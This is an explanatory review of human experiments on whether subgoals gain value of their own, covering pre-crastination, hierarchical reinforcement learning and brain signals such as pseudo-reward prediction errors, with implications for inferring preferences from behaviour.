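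## Experiments on whether subgoals become rewarding in themselves

Suppose the woman has gone to the post office by way of the café for months, and then the post office moves to the other side of town. If the café mattered to her only as a step towards posting letters, she should stop going there. If she still heads there with a letter to post, the café or the walk has some pull of its own. How often this happens matters for value learning, because people would keep pursuing such a subgoal after it had stopped being useful to them.

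Much of the work with devaluation tests used rats that had learned to press a lever for food. To devalue the food, the researcher lets a rat eat until it is full and then puts it back in the box with the lever. The psychologist Fiery Cushman explains in *The Paradox of Automatic Planning* that under some conditions the full rat leaves the lever alone, as an animal with a goal in mind should, but under others it keeps pressing, which psychologists take as a sign of habit.

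A researcher can test whether a subgoal has become rewarding in itself by removing the final goal, or breaking the link between the two, and seeing whether people still pursue the subgoal. The six-box experiment by Huys and colleagues included a small test of this kind, in which people sometimes still paid to reach a box when they had no moves left to collect the reward beyond it.

The woman might persist because she has stored a sequence of turns or because she likes the coffee. She might also have learned that turning left outside her office tends to end well, or that aiming for the café does. If she had learned to aim for the café, she would find another way there if her usual street closed.

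### Choosing goals out of habit

In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) proposed that people often choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Their example is a journalist who sets out every morning to get interviews because interviews have been rewarding before. The journalist still has to plan the steps, since interviewing a president takes different arrangements from interviewing a dissident.

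Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe one of the experiments. On each trial, people chose between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen, and the other two usually led to a red one. All four had the same low probability of leading to a green screen. Someone who chose action 1 was therefore aiming for blue, and landing on green was an accident.

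Suppose someone chooses action 1, lands on green and earns 4 points. A planner has no reason to behave differently next time, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. Someone who simply learns from reward will update a stored value:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

α is the learning rate. With α at 0.5 and an old value of zero, the new value is 2. If the person assigns this value to action 1, they will favour action 1 more but not action 3. If they assign it to the goal of reaching blue, they will favour action 3 more as well. In several experiments, rewards after a green screen affected people's later choices of the other action with the same goal.

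This is like a devaluation test in reverse. Cushman and Morris gave a goal credit it hadn't earned, instead of making it useless, and people became more inclined to choose it. But people did not reach the blue screen on those trials, so the result shows that aiming for blue gained value, not that arriving there was rewarding. If roadworks turned the woman back from the café and she then ran into an old friend, she might be readier to aim for the café next week without enjoying it any more when she got there.

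Some participants may instead have wrongly concluded that aiming for blue made a profitable green screen more likely. That would be a mistake in planning rather than a habit. One way to check would be to offer larger rewards. In a related task where planning improved people's earnings, they planned more when each reward was worth five times as much. Kool and colleagues therefore predict that larger rewards would make people rely less on habit when choosing goals. If they are right, an observer would learn more about what someone wants from their high-stakes decisions than from their low-stakes ones.

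### Learned values and stored sequences

In Dezfouli and Balleine's account of habit, people plan with stored sequences of actions. This could also explain behaviour that looks like learning from reward, without assuming that people attach learned values to single steps. If this were true of everyone, a person who kept passing through a useless subgoal would only be finishing a routine.

*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) tested this with a game in which people chose left or right twice. Going left first led to a green screen 80% of the time and a yellow one 20% of the time, and going right first reversed those odds. Suppose someone goes left, lands on yellow, chooses left again and wins. Someone who plans ahead should start the next round by going right, since that usually leads to yellow. Someone relying on learned values will start by going left again, because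 going left was just followed by a win.

In earlier versions of the game, a win looked the same however the player had reached it. A player who ran "left, left" as a unit, without attending to the screen in between, would know only that the sequence had won. Even a planner would then repeat it, and so would seem to be relying on learned values. Morris and Cushman removed this ambiguity by using rewards from −5 to 5 points and showing which second choice had produced each reward. A planner with stored sequences could now see that the points had come from yellow. In simulations with 1,000 artificial players of each kind, only those with learned values still tended to repeat a rewarded first choice however they had got the reward.

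The 96 people in the analysis, who each played 125 rounds, showed the same tendency. Each extra point raised the odds of repeating the first choice by about 17%, and planning also clearly influenced their choices. They used stored sequences too. After a reward, people who repeated their first choice were more likely to repeat their second, even when they had landed on a different screen, and they did so faster.

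The argument depends on people treating the rewards as amounts. A player who sorted every result into "win" or "loss" could have produced the pattern with sequences alone. This is unlikely, because people's choices varied with the size of the reward. The experiment shows that single steps can gain a learned value. But every first choice in the game was a step towards points, so the experiment doesn't show how long that value would last if the steps no longer led to points.

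### Strategies and rules that used to pay

People can also learn values for whole strategies. In Eckstein and Collins (2020), *Computational evidence for hierarchically structured reinforcement learning in humans*, people learned by trial and error which item to give to each of four aliens. The right answers depended on the season, so people had to learn three sets, one per season. The average reward also differed by season, at 6.25, 5 and 3.75.

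In the model that best explained the results, each reward updates both the value of giving that item to that alien and the value of the whole strategy for the season, using the same rule as above. A large reward for one alien therefore also makes a person more likely to use the strategy's answers for the other three.

When clouds hid the season, people's accuracy improved over the first four trials, before any alien had appeared twice. They could not have relearned the answer for any alien by then, so they must have been working out which stored strategy to use. People were also more accurate in seasons with higher rewards, and preferred those seasons when choosing between two. Most of the results held in three separate samples.

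We would expect people who want points to prefer seasons that give more of them. People may also have been more accurate in those seasons because they tried harder. In a devaluation test, people would have chosen again after all the seasons were changed to give the same number of points.

Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, came closer to such a test by taking the rewards away. Their 86 participants watched a cloud of moving, coloured shapes and judged its colour, shape or direction, depending on the rule indicated by a symbol on the screen. For one rule, a correct answer had an 85% chance of earning a reward, compared with 15% for the other two. After several hundred trials and a six-minute break, participants did 192 more trials, knowing that they could no longer earn rewards.

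People were still better at applying the previously rewarded rule. Their odds of a correct answer were 15% higher than for the other rules, enough to raise accuracy from 75% to about 77.5%, and they answered about 1.7% faster. Ballard and colleagues had also predicted that people would find it harder to apply another rule when the previously rewarded rule competed with it, as they would if following that rule had become an inflexible habit. They found no reliable sign of this difficulty.

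Extra practice at seeing the relevant feature probably doesn't explain the lasting advantage, because people had already trained on all three rules and did not improve faster on the highly rewarded rule during the rewarded trials. However, the symbol always indicated which rule to use, so the results show that past rewards help people carry out a goal, but not whether people would choose that goal once it was no longer rewarded.

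Some evidence suggests that people keep pursuing a goal after it stops affecting their reward. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, people chose between actions that could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. The gold circle was valuable only on trials where the goal was to seek reward, and the black circle was harmful only on trials where the goal was to avoid punishment. People tended to keep avoiding the black circle when that goal no longer applied. They may have come to want to avoid it for its own sake, or they may have had trouble switching between instructions. Either way, an observer should be careful about inferring people's current preferences from the places they keep avoiding, since their reason for avoiding them may no longer apply.

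### Goals that pay nothing

People will also work towards an arbitrary goal that earns them nothing. In Molinaro, Colas and colleagues' *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 175 people played an online game in which they chose a potion and tried to find its recipe. If they added the right ingredients in the right order, they saw a flask fill up on the screen but received nothing else. They still learned, succeeding on 51% of attempts at two-ingredient potions (compared with 8% for guessing) and 33% of attempts at four-ingredient potions (compared with 4% for guessing).

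The full flask may not have been rewarding in itself. It showed people that the recipe was correct, and a person can learn from information without enjoying it. The participants may also have wanted to do well in the experiment.

The choice of potions says more about why people take up such goals. Molinaro and colleagues proposed that people keep track of how much of the search remains, even while every attempt is failing. They approximated this as

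1 − (number of sequences tried ÷ number of possible sequences)

A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible sequences. After a player has tried three different sequences and failed, the remaining search is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75, although the player's success rate is still zero. The remaining search drops to zero once the player finds the recipe. A model that included remaining search predicted people's choices of potion better than one that tracked changes in their success rate, though people differed in how they chose.

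A person may therefore take up a goal because they still have something to find out, and drop it once they succeed. An observer who saw someone spend half an hour trying to make the purple potion could easily conclude that the person wanted purple potions. A better test would be whether the person kept making the potion after learning the recipe.

### Why people pick up the nearer bucket

In all these experiments, people could pursue a goal with little physical effort. Rosenbaum, Gong and Potts (2014), in *Pre-Crastination*, found that people did extra physical work to complete a subgoal sooner. They asked students to walk down an alley, pick up one of two buckets and carry it to the far end, doing whichever was easier. Students tended to take the bucket nearer the start and carry it farther, though the researchers had expected them to take the one nearer the end. After nine experiments,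 the researchers called this tendency pre-crastination, meaning haste to complete a subgoal even when it takes extra effort.

Students said they were trying to finish sooner, but Angleton, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-crastination and path planning*, report that the two methods took equally long. They also argue that impulsiveness doesn't explain the preference for the near bucket. The preference persisted when students had to wait up to four seconds while watching for a signal at the far end of the alley, and people with higher impulsiveness scores were no more likely to take the near bucket.

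Rosenbaum and colleagues suggested that picking up a bucket clears an item from a mental to-do list. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Get It Over With*, Rosenbaum says people want to relieve the stress of holding such items in memory. On this account, picking up the bucket need not be rewarding, since it only ends a small burden.

We can't tell from a student's choice of bucket whether picking it up brings relief or reward. Suppose the alley is 16 feet long and the buckets stand 4 and 12 feet from the start. Let m be the mental effort of each foot a student walks with the pick-up still on their mind, and c the physical effort of each foot they carry a bucket. The near bucket takes a total effort of 4m + 12c and the far one 12m + 4c, so the student takes the near bucket if m is larger than c. Now suppose that remembering takes no effort, but that picking up a bucket brings a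 reward R, which shrinks by m for every foot of delay. The near bucket is then worth R − 4m − 12c and the far one R − 12m − 4c, so the student again takes the near bucket if m is larger than c.

Adding a memory task is more informative, because it should make an unfinished subgoal more burdensome but gives no obvious reason for completing it to become more rewarding. Angleton and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to bring back two buckets in one trip. Most picked up the nearer bucket on the way out, although they could have left it until the way back, and they were more likely to pick it up early when they also had to remember a list.

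Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Precrastination and Time Perspective*, ran a version of the original task with 81 students in China. In the first five trials, 62 of them (76.5%) took the near bucket at least once. In the next five, while counting down in threes from a given number, 74 (91.4%) did. The first figure is weaker evidence of a preference for the near bucket than it looks, because someone choosing at random would take it at least once in five trials 97% of the time. The other 19 students took the far bucket all five times. Random choice would produce only two or three such students, so a sizeable minority reliably avoided the extra carrying.

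The students took the near bucket more often while counting, and almost half said they had felt overwhelmed and wanted to relieve the mental load. But the counting trials always came second, so tiredness or familiarity with the task could also have contributed. Ma and Zhang also note evidence that people hurry to start a subgoal rather than to complete it. If so, a reward for completion would not explain the haste.

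Richter (2015), in a commentary also titled *Pre-crastination*, doubts that the bucket experiments show anything new. The students had to choose the easier task, and picking up a bucket early and carrying it farther may have felt easier. They may also have wanted to show what they could do, preferred to keep busy, or learned from experience that effort tends to bring rewards. Richter allows that Rosenbaum and colleagues could be right, but points out that the students' motive can't be inferred from their choices alone.

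Later experiments extended the idea from lifting buckets to making decisions. Angleton and colleagues describe a study in which people answered each yes-or-no question twice and did most of their thinking before the first answer, although they knew that only the second counted. In their own first experiment, 40 students clicked on six numbered targets in order, one of which stayed hidden until they said they were ready. The students seemed to prepare for that target as soon as it appeared, even when they would not need it until later. However, their score depended on speed, and the researchers calculated that preparing immediately was the fastest of the four strategies they compared. The result is therefore poor evidence that people hurry even when hurrying leaves them worse off.

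### Reinforcement, felt reward and considered value

"Subgoals become rewarding" can mean three things. Reaching the café might reinforce the woman's behaviour, making her more likely to go there again. She might feel pleased when she gets there. Or she might value going there on reflection, and still choose it after calmly considering what it does for her and what else she could do.

People can feel drawn to a subgoal, or satisfied by completing it, without thinking it worth pursuing. In *Habits of thought* (2022), Morris describes people who mindlessly take their usual route to work even though they know it is closed. They would not defend doing so. Someone can also feel satisfaction at crossing "buy stamps" off a list and still see no point in buying stamps they don't need.

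The evidence is best for reinforcement, but most of it doesn't test whether completing a subgoal is itself reinforcing. In the experiments with coloured screens, aliens and moving shapes, the reinforcement came from points or money, which made people more likely to choose a goal or better at carrying it out. The potion game comes closer, since a full flask was the only result people got, but the potion they chose was the final goal of the trial rather than a step towards something else. Researchers can use brain recordings to look for a pseudo-reward signal at the moment someone reaches a subgoal, which choices can't reveal.

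The evidence for felt reward is mainly the reports of people carrying buckets, who described hurry and relief more than pleasure. None of the experiments tested considered value, meaning whether people still value a subgoal after thinking it over. Taking the near bucket might pass such a test. A student who learned that it meant more carrying and saved no time could reasonably answer that having one less thing to keep in mind was worth a few extra steps.

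An algorithm given only people's choices could fit all three cases by assigning the café a reward of its own, but it would then send the woman there on days when she has no use for it. To tell the cases apart, a researcher could cancel the final goal partway through some trials, let people reach the subgoal anyway, and see whether they choose it more often afterwards. Asking people how they felt when they reached the subgoal would address the second claim. For the third, the researcher would have to tell people that the subgoal no longer leads to the goal, give them time to think, and let them choose again.

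## Brain signals when a subgoal comes nearer or recedes

Suppose the café moves while the woman is on her way there. The new address is further from her office but nearer to the post office, so the whole errand takes as long as before. A flat learner tracks only the reward for posting the letter, so its reward prediction error would be zero. A learner with a stored routine for reaching the café would also have a negative pseudo-reward prediction error, because the pseudo-reward at the end of the routine is now further away.

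We could not tell from her route which kind of learner she is, because a flat policy can produce the same actions as a hierarchical one. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for the second error in the brain, mostly in two regions that respond when results are better or worse than expected. One is the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The other is the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, especially a part called the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Both receive input from dopamine-releasing neurons, whose bursts and pauses in firing resemble reward prediction errors.

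### A package that jumps

Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested the prediction with a video game. People used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then to a house. The truck turned to face a random direction after every move, so each step took some thought. On two-thirds of trials, the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

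Put the truck at (−3, 0), the house at (3, 0) and the package at (0, 4). The truck is 5 units from the package and the package is 5 units from the house, so the whole trip is 10 units. If the package jumps to (5, 0), the truck has to drive 8 units to reach it, past the house, and then 2 units back. The trip is still 10 units long. All the places that keep it at 10 lie on an ellipse:

x²/25 + y²/16 = 1

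By moving the package along such an ellipse, the researchers could change the distance to the subgoal without changing the distance to the goal.

In their simulations, being d steps from a target has a value of 0.9^d. If each unit is one step and the jump takes no time, the value of the package before the jump is 0.9^5 = 0.59 and the value of the delivery is 0.9^10 = 0.35. The jump to (5, 0) lowers the first value to 0.9^8 = 0.43, an error of −0.16, and leaves the second unchanged. Other jumps produce different combinations:

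| The package jumps to | Distance to package | Whole trip | Reward prediction error | Pseudo-reward prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 8 | 10 | 0 | −0.16 |
| (−5, 0) | 2 | 10 | 0 | +0.22 |
| (0, −4) | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 6 | +0.18 | +0.14 |

The jump to (0, −4) is the control. The driver sees the package move and has to change direction, but the distances to the package and the house don't change.

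In the first experiment, nine people made about 190 deliveries each while the researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG). Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the package jumped away, the voltage at the top of the head was more negative than after a control jump. Unexpectedly bad results usually produce a similar dip, which many researchers trace to the anterior cingulate, but the dip in this experiment peaked later than usual. Nine people is a very small sample, so the fMRI experiments matter more. They measured changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is more active.

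Thirty other people did the task in a scanner, with jumps that moved the package further away by varying amounts. Activity rose with the size of the setback in the dorsal anterior cingulate, the anterior insula on both sides, and the lingual gyrus, which is part of the visual cortex. These results held after the researchers controlled for how far the package had moved across the screen. In separate tests of smaller structures, the habenula and the right amygdala were more active after a setback than after a control jump. The habenula is thought to suppress dopamine neurons, so its response fits a negative error. The nucleus accumbens showed no reliable effect.

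The third experiment tested 14 people with jumps that brought the package closer. This time the researchers looked specifically at the nucleus accumbens and found a response on the right side but not the left. The result was only just significant at the usual 5% level. Because they tested both sides, chance alone would produce at least one such result up to about 10% of the time.

All of this assumes that people got no ordinary reward from collecting the package. If they enjoyed collecting it, even a flat learner would have a reward prediction error when the package moved. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues therefore showed 22 people two packages at a time and asked which they would rather deliver. People value sooner rewards more, so someone who enjoyed collecting packages should have leaned towards the nearer one. The participants strongly preferred the shorter overall trip, but the distance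 to the package made no detectable difference, even when the two trips were about equally long.

Surprisingly, unlike the students who hurried to pick up the nearer bucket, people here showed no sign of wanting to collect a package sooner, even though it would have taken no extra effort. Perhaps a package on a screen doesn't occupy people's minds as an unfinished task does. These people were not the ones scanned, so the researchers could not check whether those with the strongest brain responses cared least about the nearer package.

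### Two errors at the same moment

A person who reaches a subgoal may learn at the same moment both how well the last action went and how well the whole routine went. *Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that used a gambling game to separate the two. On each of 120 trials, 28 people chose one of two casinos and then played two of its four slot machines. Each machine paid between 0 and 5 points. Players won 10 cents if their points reached the casino's target for that trial, and otherwise lost 10 cents.

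Suppose a player needs 6 points for a casino to pay out and has 5 from the first machine. The player expects 3 points from the second machine but gets only 1, so the prediction error for that machine is −2. The total still reaches 6, and the casino pays out. If the player had expected to win only half the time in this casino, the prediction error for the casino is positive. Both errors arise when the second machine stops, and they were uncorrelated across trials.

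Activity in the ventral striatum tracked the errors for the first machine, the second machine and the casino. The evidence was weakest for the second machine (p < 0.02), which matters most for the claim of two simultaneous signals. Mas-Herrero, Sescousse and colleagues (2019), in *The contribution of striatal pseudo-reward prediction errors to value-based decision-making*, also point out that Diuk and colleagues' model kept the player's expectation of winning fixed from the choice of casino until the result. In the example, a player with 5 of the 6 points would already be confident of winning. The response to the first machine could therefore be an ordinary reward prediction error about money.

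By 2013, the delivery task had provided the best evidence for a subgoal signal in the anterior cingulate, and the casino experiment had provided the best evidence for one in the ventral striatum. Both experiments measured blood oxygen, which reflects the combined activity of many neurons. Chiang and Wallis (2018), in *Neuronal encoding in prefrontal cortex during hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained two monkeys on a version of the delivery task and recorded from single neurons in three frontal areas. A small number of neurons responded to pseudo-reward prediction errors, all of them in the anterior cingulate.

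This supports the location that the human experiments suggested, and recordings from single neurons are much more direct evidence than measurements of blood oxygen. But the recordings covered few neurons and none in the striatum, so they can't settle whether the striatum has a signal of its own. Monkeys also have to learn the task from repeated rewards, because they can't be told what the package is for. This gives the package many chances to become rewarding in itself.

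### Points that people should avoid

*Electrophysiological responses of medial prefrontal cortex to feedback at different levels* (Shahnazian, Shulver and Holroyd, 2018) used a simpler casino task to look for both errors in the medial prefrontal cortex. Each slot machine paid either 0 or 5 points. Players always won 10 cents if they had 10 points and always lost 10 cents if they had none. If they had 5, they won 40% of the time in one casino and 60% in the other. The researchers measured the reward positivity, a difference in scalp voltage between good and bad results that appears about 300 milliseconds after the result. Most studies locate its source in the medial prefrontal cortex, though this is not certain.

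The analysis included 24 people. The voltage was about 4.2 microvolts more positive after they received 5 points than after they received none, but only about 0.3 microvolts more positive after they won money than after they lost it, and this second difference was not reliable. People were clearly paying attention to the money, because they returned to a casino more often after winning there, however many points they had received. They also returned to a slot machine more often after it gave them points, whether they had won or lost money at the casino.

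To test whether the signal appeared simply because people like getting points, Shahnazian and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 24 people (after exclusions), who learned that fewer points were better. The reward positivity now appeared after 0 points instead of 5. The signal therefore depended on what the points meant for the current task, and instructions were enough to reverse it.

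The reversed version does not rule out a flat learner who responds to points as information about money. On average across the two casinos, a good result on either machine raised the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, so such a learner should respond about equally to both machines, as people did. The money results are better evidence against this explanation. A player with 5 points had roughly an even chance of winning, so the casino's result was just as informative as a machine's. Yet even when the result was unpredictable, the signals for winning and losing differed by only about 0.8 microvolts, again not reliably. The difference may have been small partly because the money result came three seconds after the player's last choice, while points came after one second, and longer delays weaken this signal.

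A strictly hierarchical learner doesn't fit all the results either. In the first version, the difference between good and bad results on the second machine was about twice as large when the first machine had paid (6.2 versus 3.1 microvolts). If each machine were a separate subgoal, the result on the first should not affect this difference. Shahnazian and colleagues suggest that the signal grows when someone reaches a subgoal and secures the final goal at the same moment.

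The instructions also told people to look for the casino most likely to pay money and the machines most likely to give points. So the experiment is good evidence about what happens once someone has a subgoal, but not about whether they would have set it themselves.

### When the goal and the subgoal both move

Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues reported two more fMRI experiments with the delivery task in *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (2019). In the first, the package jumped closer to the truck without changing the length of the trip. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex of 30 people was higher after these jumps than after control jumps. Activity in this region had also risen in 2011 when the package moved away from the truck.

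A learner can't use a signal that rises after both good and bad news to decide whether to repeat an action or avoid it. The signal could instead indicate that something important has changed and that now is a good time to learn. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues favour this interpretation. However, activity rose with the size of the setback in 2011, but did not rise with the size of the improvement in the new experiment. The improvements were all of similar size, so the experiment was a poor test of this.

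The medial prefrontal cortex might instead be responding to how far the subgoal is from the goal, because when the package moves closer to the truck along the ellipse, it also moves away from the house. For example, a jump from (0, 4) to (−5, 0) shortens the first leg from 5 units to 2 and lengthens the second from 5 to 8. Under either explanation, the signal would depend on dividing the trip at the package.

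In the second experiment, with 40 people, every jump changed both the distance to the package and the length of the whole trip. The researchers expected the medial prefrontal cortex to respond to both changes, but it responded only to the change in the length of the whole trip. They found no response to the subgoal, even with a more lenient statistical test.

The two changes were moderately correlated (0.31), which made a separate subgoal signal harder to detect. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people attended to the whole trip once it started to vary. People also lost points for inefficient driving in this experiment, so they had another reason to think about the whole trip. If attention explains the result, a person's brain may respond to a subgoal only when nothing more important is changing. The woman might hardly react to the café's move if she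 learned at the same time that the post office was about to close.

### Preferring the key that opens more boxes

Unlike these experiments, one by Mas-Herrero and colleagues tested whether people with a stronger subgoal signal choose differently. It used two keys and a series of locked boxes. One key opened its box 70% of the time, but an open box contained money only 30% of the time. The other key opened its box 30% of the time, and an open box contained money 70% of the time. Both keys therefore led to money on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of trials.

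The two errors are easy to tell apart here. Suppose someone has learned these probabilities, and count the money as a reward of 1 and opening a box as a pseudo-reward of 1. When a box stays locked, the expected reward falls by 0.21 with either key. But the pseudo-reward prediction error is −0.7 with the key that usually works and −0.3 with the other. When a box opens, the errors are:

| Key | Reward prediction error | Pseudo-reward prediction error |
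|---|---|---|
| Opens 70% of boxes | 0.30 − 0.21 = +0.09 | 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 |
| Opens 30% of boxes | 0.70 − 0.21 = +0.49 | 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 |

In 58% of their free choices, the 20 people in the scanner picked the key that opened more boxes. That share rose from 54% in the first half to 62% in the second. Eight people clearly preferred this key, and nobody clearly preferred the other. A second group of 19 showed the same kind of preference when arbitrary symbols replaced the keys and locks, so experience with real keys and locks doesn't explain it. A wish to know the outcome early doesn't explain it either. A locked box meant certain failure, so that wish would have led people to choose the less popular key, which produced more locked boxes.

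Activity in the ventral striatum tracked both errors. People whose striatum responded more to pseudo-reward prediction errors than to reward prediction errors more strongly preferred the key that opened more boxes (a correlation of 0.57). With only 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.8. Neither response reliably predicted the preference on its own.

The two errors were also correlated (0.61). Mas-Herrero and colleagues cautiously attributed everything the two had in common to the reward prediction error. But they calculated both errors with the same fixed learning rate for everyone. If some people learned faster or slower than that, part of their true reward prediction error could have been mistaken for a response to the subgoal.

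People lost nothing by preferring one key, since the keys paid equally well. The researchers could have measured the subgoal's influence by lowering the popular key's payoff until people stopped choosing it.

### The disagreement over the ventral striatum

Later papers sometimes describe the early findings differently. Mas-Herrero and colleagues cite the 2011 delivery experiments as evidence of a subgoal signal in the ventral striatum, but add that the 2019 experiments did not replicate it. The 2019 paper describes the 2011 study as testing only setbacks and finding no effect in the nucleus accumbens. That is accurate for the 30 people who saw the package move away, but it leaves out the 14 who saw it come closer. The table follows the original reports where possible.

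| Study | Method | Sample | Medial prefrontal cortex | Ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues, 2011 | EEG, package moves away | 9 people | More negative voltage, probably from this region | Not measured |
| Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues, 2011 | fMRI, package moves away | 30 people | Activity rises with the setback | No reliable effect |
| Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues, 2011 | fMRI, package moves closer | 14 people | Not reported | Response on the right side only |
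| Diuk and colleagues, 2013 | fMRI, casino | 28 people | No subgoal signal, according to Shahnazian and colleagues | Tracks errors for machines and casino |
| Chiang and Wallis, 2018 | Single neurons, delivery task | 2 monkeys | A few neurons respond | Not recorded |
| Shahnazian and colleagues, 2018 | EEG, casino | 24 people, then 24 more | Response to points but not money | Not measured |
| Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues, 2019 | fMRI, package moves closer | 30 people | Activity rises | No reliable effect |
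| Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues, 2019 | fMRI, package and whole trip both change | 40 people | Response to the whole trip only | No response to distance |
| Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2019 | fMRI, keys and boxes | 20 people | Not analysed | Tracks both errors |

The rows are not all independent. The 2011 experiment with 14 people and the 2019 experiment with 30 used nearly the same task. The two papers list the same age range, average age, number of men and run times, so some people may appear in both samples. If so, the 2019 result is more a sign that the effect disappeared as the sample grew than a failed replication.

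The ventral striatum responded to subgoals in the casino and box experiments, but mostly not in the delivery task. In the first two, the screen showed a clear result, such as a number of points or an open lock, that was closely connected to winning money. In the delivery task, people had to judge a change in distance for themselves, and the change affected the effort needed to reach the package. In the 2019 experiment with 40 people, an area on the border of the ventral striatum did respond to an unexpected bonus of 25 points, which people could exchange for money. This suggests that the scanner could detect a response there.

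Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the medial prefrontal cortex deals with effort and the ventral striatum with money. But paying for deliveries was not enough to produce a striatal response in their first 2019 experiment, where 30 people earned 10 cents for each one. The division also doesn't fit the EEG casino task, where the signal thought to come from the medial prefrontal cortex followed points that took no effort to collect. A new experiment could, for example, announce progress in the delivery task with a number on the screen. If the striatum then responded, how people learned of their progress would matter more than whether it concerned effort or money.

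Later work addresses the question less directly. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* (2024) reports EEG evidence that people compute several prediction errors at once, each based on a different understanding of the task. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports single-neuron recordings in monkeys that suggest frontal areas and the striatum have different roles in learning. Both studies make it more plausible that the two regions could respond differently to subgoals, but neither tested a subgoal that moved while the final goal stayed the same. Alejandro and Holroyd (2024) propose a theory in which the anterior cingulate guides the search for food by hierarchical planning, but they do not test the signal again.

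### Surprise, attention and re-planning

A response in the anterior cingulate may not be a learning signal about reward. As Alexander and Brown explain, researchers can interpret a prediction error either as a gap between expected and actual reward or as a sign that something is salient or new. Surprise at the package jumping can't explain the delivery results, because control jumps were just as common. But people could still be surprised by how much closer or further away the package was, which would fit a rise in activity after both good and bad jumps. This would also mean they were tracking their distance from the subgoal, so it weakens the case for a signed teaching signal more than the case for hierarchical planning.

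Attention is harder to rule out, since a package further from the truck may require a larger eye movement. But in earlier EEG studies, sudden shifts of attention made the voltage more positive, whereas setbacks made it more negative. Brain areas that control eye movements responded to jumps in general, but not to the size of the setback. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex rose when the package came closer, whereas it should have fallen if the region had been responding to the distance between truck and package.

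Extra re-planning is an unlikely explanation for these brain signals. People have to re-plan after any jump, and control jumps required the sharpest change of direction. In the first 2019 experiment, people took 700 milliseconds to move again after the package came closer and 660 after a control jump, which was not a reliable difference. The 2011 EEG results also held after the researchers controlled for the speed and accuracy of the next movement. However, people could have re-planned while driving without slowing down.

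When the package jumped far from the truck, the whole trip stayed the same length, but people may have thought for a moment that the delivery would take longer, and so more effort. A flat learner who made this mistake would have an ordinary reward prediction error. The choice test counts against this explanation, because people compared whole trips without favouring the one with the shorter first leg. But in that test they were looking at a still picture, not driving. Asking people immediately after a jump whether the delivery had become longer would help check this.

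### What a subgoal signal says about value

If roadworks make the café harder to reach, the woman can learn from the pseudo-reward prediction error to take a different turning next time she aims for it. Pseudo-reward applies only during the routine, so an observer who saw her response to the roadworks in a brain scan could infer that she was aiming for the café, but not that she valued it.

In one version of the reversed-points experiment, people's brains responded to 5 points as success, and in the other they responded to 0 points as success. The second group responded this way because they were pursuing a subgoal the researchers had assigned them shortly before, not because they valued having no points.

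The evidence is divided on whether the signal also affects what people choose. People choosing between packages ignored how soon they would reach each one, while people choosing between keys came to prefer the one that opened more boxes. The package group could see both distances and work out the better trip, but the key group had to learn from experience, so opening a box could reinforce the choice of key before they knew whether it led to a reward. If this explains the difference, subgoals will distort choices most while people are still learning how their actions lead to what they want, and an observer should give those early choices less weight.

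None of the human experiments cancelled the final goal partway through a trial. In the delivery task, researchers could announce that the house was closed and then move the package. A person who had given up on the delivery should no longer respond to the package's distance. If the person had stopped trying to deliver the package but still responded, that would suggest the package had become rewarding in itself.

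## Brain activity during multi-step plans

The package and casino experiments measured how people's brains reacted to one piece of news about a subgoal. They do not show whether the brain keeps a whole plan divided into parts while a person carries it out. The woman with the letter could start with a short list in mind (café, then post office) or with a long list of every turn. If she uses the short list, her hesitations and brain activity should depend on how many parts of the errand remain, regardless of the number of turns.

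### Stations and line changes

Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, tested this with an invented subway. Volunteers learned a map on which each line had its own colour. Two days later they navigated the network from memory in an fMRI scanner, pressing a key for north, south, east or west at every station. The screen no longer showed which line they were on. They earned money for reaching their destination, but the program could cancel a journey at any step, which gave them a reason to take the shortest route.

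A small map shows how the design separates the two kinds of plan. A red line runs east from the starting station. It crosses a green line after two stations and meets a blue line after four. Both of these lines run north. Three stations north of the red line, the green line crosses a yellow line that runs east and west.

| Trip | Stations | Interchanges | Line changes | Doubling back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
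| Red for 4 stations, blue for 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Red for 2, green for 3, yellow east for 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red for 2, green for 3, yellow west for 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column is the number of stations minus the distance in blocks between start and destination. The third trip has six stations, and its destination is one block east and three north of the start, so the value is 6 − 4 = 2. A flat plan is equally long for all three trips because it lists every station. A hierarchical plan lists only the lines, so it is shortest for the first trip.

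The 20 people in the analysis took longer to press a key when more line changes remained and when the route doubled back. Once Balaguer and colleagues had accounted for these two factors, neither the number of stations left nor the number of interchanges had a detectable effect on response time.

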